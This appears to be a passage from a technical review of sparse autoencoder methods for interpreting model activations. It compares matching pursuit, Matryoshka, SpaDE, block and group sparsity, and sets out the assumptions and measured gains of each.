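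Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on 20 synthetic features. Eleven were general, and three of those had three specific features each. Standard and BatchTopK autoencoders merged specific features with general ones. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels apart but gave features at the same level directions that pointed partly away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered the structure both between and within levels when features at the same level overlapped a little or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly.

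Matching pursuit also explained more of the variance in activation vectors from four vision models than the other autoencoders did with the same number of active units. In CLIP, which represents both images and captions, it produced more units that respond to both. Most units of the standard autoencoders responded mainly to one or the other.

The SynthSAEBench tests showed that better reconstruction isn't evidence that the units are correct. Matching pursuit may work well for small, tidy hierarchies but still find accidental combinations in larger sets of features.

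### Features that persist through a text

Some features are hard for a dictionary to represent because they last for many tokens. Sun and colleagues found dense units in the middle layers that stay active through long stretches of text and seem to track its current subject. One pair of opposite units separated passages with facts about a casino from passages about a search for a buyer in one text, and passages about healthcare from passages about a press conference in another.

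To test this, they pushed the model's activations towards one unit or the other and let the model continue the text. A second language model then judged which unit the continuation matched, using examples of each. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judgement was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These 11 pairs are probably not typical, but the directions may work like storage slots whose content depends on the text. If so, no single explanation of such a unit would be right for every text.

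A lasting feature also adds to the penalty at every token, although it brings little new information after the first. A temporal autoencoder could avoid this by predicting each activation vector from earlier tokens and sparsely encoding only the prediction error. A dense variable that changes on 1% of tokens could then become sparse, like the object positions that Klindt and colleagues measured in videos. This method assumes that features rarely change unpredictably, rather than that they are rarely active. It would help less with parts of speech, which change at nearly every token and are only partly predictable.

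### What each encoder assumes

The choice of encoder affects which features a dictionary can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, explain this through the set of activation vectors that activate a unit. In a standard or JumpReLU autoencoder, this set lies on one side of a flat boundary. The unit can match a concept perfectly only if such a boundary separates the concept from all others.

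Suppose one concept forms a cluster at distance 1 from the origin and another forms a cluster at distance 5 in the same direction. A unit that becomes active beyond 0.5 in that direction responds to both. If there are also clusters on the other sides of the nearer one, no flat boundary can isolate it. Hindupur and colleagues tested autoencoders on two-dimensional data that posed this kind of problem. Standard and JumpReLU units reached an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 for one that it could not.

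TopK has a different weakness, because it uses the same number of units for every input. In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space had between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it could use more units than the cluster had dimensions, so enough units for the 126-dimensional cluster would be far too many for the 6-dimensional one.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which each unit has a reference point instead of a threshold. A unit's activation depends on how close the input is to the unit's reference point compared with the other units' points, and the activations add to 1. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 for both kinds of cluster. In a test on the vision model DINOv2's representations of images from ten classes, SpaDE's best units also matched the classes more closely than the other autoencoders'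 best units did.

These tests suit SpaDE because Hindupur and colleagues deliberately used concepts that exclude each other. In a language model, "French" and "physics" can be active on the same token, and the sum of their directions may be far from the reference point of either. SpaDE might then need a separate unit for French texts about physics. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of how to match an autoencoder to the data, not as the best design for every purpose.

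The table compares the alternatives, including the block method of Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, which allows only a few groups of directions to be active at once.

| Method | Main assumption | Measured gain | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | A small set of general units should already give a rough reconstruction | Best F1 score in SynthSAEBench, 0.88 | Distorts features at the same level in the 20-feature test |
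| Matching pursuit | Features at different levels are at right angles | More variance explained in four vision models | Recovers features poorly in SynthSAEBench |
| SpaDE | Concepts lie in separate regions | F1 score of 1, against at most 0.5 for standard units | Tested only on concepts that exclude each other |
| Blocks | Features are small groups of directions | Shorter descriptions of DINOv3 activations | Dense features would keep their blocks active |

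The gains were measured on different tests, so they don't show which method is best overall. Each method keeps some sparsity but adds an assumption about how the active units are arranged, and that assumption also needs evidence.

### Sparse as groups

Many of these features could still be sparse if one counts groups of directions instead of single directions. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation vector is a sum of many low-dimensional features, each absent from most inputs. The weekday circle fits this description because most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays, although its two coordinates are dense when a text mentions one.

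Penalizing directions as a group could also help when variation is spread across many of them. In the example with 100 directions, the L1 penalty treats every coordinate separately and leaves 0.04% of the energy. If the penalty were instead λ times the length of the 100-dimensional component, with the same λ, the best code would shorten this component from about 1 to 0.7, just as it shortens the cue, and about half of the energy would remain. But the autoencoder would first have to be given the groups or learn them.

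The evidence for this version is still limited. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of units in GPT-2 and found few interpretable multi-dimensional features. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. The claim also needs a limit on group size, since a single group containing every direction would describe any data. The blocks that Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found in DINOv3 are more informative because they typically have only two to four dimensions.

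Position and confidence are present at every token, so grouping doesn't make them sparse. For features like these, Sun and colleagues suggest setting aside part of the autoencoder for dense subspaces. The sparsity penalty could then apply only to the rest of the activation vector.
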